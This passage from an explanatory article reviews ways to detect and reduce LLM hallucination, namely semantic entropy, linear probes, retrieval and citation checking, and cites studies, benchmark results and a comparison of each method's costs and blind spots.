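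Those models are now several generations old, so 0.790 is a poor guide to how well the method would work on GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers still treat semantic entropy as a standard method, though. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls it state of the art but computationally demanding, and offers a way to estimate it with less computation. HalluScan compares it with other methods, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026) used the original detector, with 25 samples per prompt, to test what such methods miss.

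### Errors that the model repeats

If a model has learned from many web pages that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it may say so ten times out of ten. The entropy is then 0, as it was for Paris. The score depends only on the model's own answers, so it can't distinguish a fact from a falsehood that the model repeats just as consistently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with consistent errors, whether from the training text or from faulty reasoning.

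Reinforcement learning could make more errors consistent. Binary rewards can push a model to give its most likely answer every time, even if that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Ten samples that would have split about six to four then all agree, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0, but the answer is still wrong on 40 per cent of such questions. This is an idealised case, and training doesn't make every guess consistent, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays even after post-training. The possibility is still a reason to doubt that results from 2024 carry over to models that have had much more reinforcement learning.

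Sampling can also miss errors about famous subjects. If a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, most of the samples will probably repeat that wrong answer because the two names are strongly associated.

A myth that one model has learned may well be in others too, because developers train their models on much the same web pages. Asking a different model may therefore not catch the error, even though two models with different training could make different mistakes.

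### Rare facts that most models lack

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026), Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues measured how much the gaps in different models' knowledge overlap. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from the Arabic Wikipedia and wrote a question about each in both Arabic and English. They asked five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters each question eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least three-quarters of the answers were right, weak if at least a quarter were, and unknown otherwise.

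For each model, between 67 and 93 per cent of the facts were unknown, depending on the language. Popularity helped surprisingly little. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-read pages, at least 58 per cent were unknown for each model.

The models mostly missed the same facts. To compare two models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. The result was 0.75 to 0.91 for models from different families, whereas the same calculation for known facts gave 0.16 to 0.61. Chance could explain much of the overlap in unknown facts, because two models that each missed a random 85 per cent of the facts would score 0.74. Relative to chance, the facts the models knew overlapped more than the facts they didn't, which somewhat undercuts the paper's title. Still, if one model lacks a rare fact, another probably lacks it too.

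Eight answers per question is expensive at this scale, so Aijaz and colleagues checked how much they could learn from one. They flagged a fact as unknown if a single sampled answer was wrong, and measured the precision of these flags:

Precision = facts flagged as unknown that really are unknown / all facts flagged as unknown

Precision was 0.91 to 0.97, so at most about one flag in eleven was mistaken. But most of the facts were unknown, so flagging every fact would have given a precision of 0.71 to 0.88. The single answer improved on that baseline by 8 to 20 percentage points.

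A more important limit is that the researchers could mark the sampled answer wrong only because they already had the right one. The method therefore can't help a user with a new question, but it can help a developer find out what a model knows, for example to choose which training questions should get the answer "I don't know".

A trained probe can be applied to new questions. Aijaz and colleagues trained linear probes on three of the five models, using the internal activity just before the answer begins. The probes separated known from unknown facts with an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.89 to 0.95. Unlike precision, this measure doesn't rise just because unknown facts are common. A fact's popularity scored at most 0.60, so the probes weren't simply detecting popularity. But the researchers trained and tested the probes only on clear cases, leaving out the weak facts and any unknown fact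 that the model had got right even once. The probes would probably do worse in real use, where borderline cases also occur.

How often the models hedged or abstained depended heavily on the language. All five hedged more in Arabic than in English. When Llama 3.1 8B didn't know a fact, it hedged or abstained 51.5 per cent of the time in Arabic but only 5.0 per cent in English.

#### Thinking longer about a missing fact

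Developers often let models reason at length before answering, but this helps very little with facts a model lacks. Aijaz and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens that three of the reasoning models spent on unknown facts, and for each model at least 98.8 per cent of those tokens came before a wrong answer. The figure is high partly because a fact counted as "unknown" only if fewer than a quarter of the answers about it were right.

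Two models reasoned about twice as long on facts they didn't know, where reasoning was least likely to help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used an average of 412 reasoning tokens on unknown facts in Arabic and 210 on known ones, and Google's Gemma 4 12B used 1,062 and 561. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest effort setting to its highest increased its reasoning from 73 to 1,420 tokens, and the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose from 11.5 to 16.1 per cent. This may overstate the gain, because nearly half of the answers at the highest setting ran out of space before the model had finished reasoning.

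Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a system that let Gemma answer in Arabic only if one earlier sample had been right. Wrong answers fell from 90.3 to 1.6 per cent of questions, and right answers from 8.5 to 6.9 per cent. No real system could do exactly this, because the filter used the correct answers. When an idealised search handled the remaining questions, accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent, far more than any amount of reasoning achieved.

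### What search fixes

In retrieval, software finds documents related to the question and puts passages from them in the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. The documents may come from the web or from a private collection such as a law library. Retrieval can provide arbitrary facts, which the model can't work out by reasoning, and facts that have changed since training.

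Web browsing can greatly reduce hallucination. FActScore checks the individual facts in biographies that a model writes. OpenAI used it to test seven models from around the time of GPT-5 and measured hallucination rates of 3.7 to 37.7 per cent without browsing. With browsing, five of these models had rates of 1.0 to 5.7 per cent.

Search works less well when the answer requires choosing and interpreting sources. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked over 200 questions of three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so some of the answers they counted didn't misstate the law. The hallucination rates ranged from 17 per cent to 33 per cent, with Westlaw's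 tool the highest. GPT-4 without a legal database had a rate of 43 per cent, so retrieval helped but left many errors. The tests were run in 2024, and the tools have presumably improved since.

Their examples show how a model can state a falsehood even after a search. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search engine can easily find *Casey* because thousands of documents discuss it, but the text of the 1992 opinion doesn't show that it was later overruled. Westlaw's tool cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a statement that isn't in them. The rules were real and relevant, but an answer that linked to them would have misled anyone who didn't read them.

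Models also misread sources outside law, inventing details when they summarise a document in the prompt. The company Vectara has tracked such errors since 2023 and describes its tests in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

A model that can search may not do so. In many assistants, the model decides when to search, so it needs some sign that it lacks the fact, and it can miss the gap when a name is familiar. Even after searching, it can add details from memory to an answer otherwise based on a document, and the reader may not be able to tell which details those are.

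How developers connect a model to its tools also affects how often it hallucinates. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested four recent models in six configurations, without extended reasoning. Between two of these configurations, on the same measure, GPT-6.1 Sol's hallucination rate rose from 3.9 to 19.6 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 8.6 to 31.4 per cent. Changing the configuration affected the rate much more than changing the model.

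### Checking citations against their sources

*HalluHard* (2026) tests whether the sources a model cites support its claims, since a link to a real page doesn't prove that the model consulted it. The benchmark has 950 starting questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation. The model must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches for each source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and compares it with the claim.

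To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 starting questions in each subject except coding, and checked up to five claims per answer. This gave up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. For coding, they ran all 200 conversations and marked the whole reply as a hallucination if any installation step, import or function call was wrong. Checking calls one at a time hadn't worked, because the judge searched the web for functions defined in the conversation, then reported that they didn't exist.

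The table gives hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search. Both were among the leading models when the paper came out in February 2026.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
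| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search cut Opus's hallucination rate by half and GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal cases, as did Opus's on coding, so one can quote these results selectively to show that search halves hallucinations or that it does nothing. Both increases are small enough to be chance, and the safest reading is that search helped a great deal with research and medicine and had mixed effects elsewhere. The averages also combine different measures, since the coding rate is a share of replies and the others are shares of claims.

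A model without search has to cite from memory, and a true claim presumably counts as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't support it. So the very high rates without search don't mean that 84 per cent of what Opus wrote about research was false.

Search fixed the references much better than the claims. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. But the sources still did not support 29.5 per cent of Opus's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's. A reader who checked only that the linked papers existed would have missed most of these errors.

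Part of the explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, though the judge could. A model that has seen only a title and a summary has to guess what the paper found. Opus cited encyclopaedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains much of why Opus's rate was lower. A scientist might still prefer the papers.

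Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. On subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on, and the researchers think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked models about obscure and invented artworks and papers, without letting them search. The models abstained more often on the invented ones. The training text probably mentions an obscure work too rarely for a model to learn the answer, but perhaps often enough to make the title seem familiar. If models also use familiarity to decide when to search, they may not search for obscure works even when they need to.

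### Cost, access and blind spots

Semantic entropy needs ten answers on top of the one the user reads, plus the comparisons between them. Software compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing group, so ten answers need from nine comparisons, if they all agree, to 45, if they all differ. This takes little computation for a short factual question, but for a long report, where software must split the text into claims and question each one, it can take far more than generating the report did.

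A probe doesn't require sampling several answers to the same question, but it does require access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give their customers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from that activity. The probe takes little compute to run, but because it is trained to predict semantic entropy, it will probably also miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

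Users of closed models can estimate semantic entropy by sampling several answers and counting how many share each meaning. This version needs only the text and performed about as well as the version that uses the model's probabilities. Users can also have an open model compute how probable the answer's tokens are, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the answer.

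| Method | Extra cost | Access needed | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers and a comparison of their meanings | The text of the answers | Falsehoods that the model repeats |
| Linear probe | Almost none per answer, once trained | Internal activity and a set of questions with known answers | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of question, and false associations with familiar names |
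| Search before answering | A search and a longer prompt | A search tool and documents that hold the answer | Outdated or misread sources, and claims the model never looked up |
| Checking each claim against its source | A search and some reading for every claim | The text of the answer and the full sources | Errors in the sources themselves |

A system could save money by running a cheap test on every question and searching only when the test shows doubt. Aijaz and colleagues recommend something close to this, retrieving the fact or admitting ignorance wherever the model seems to lack it. That would work well for Kalai's birthday, because the sampled answers differ. But if the test is semantic entropy, the system would never look up whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because all ten answers would say that it is.
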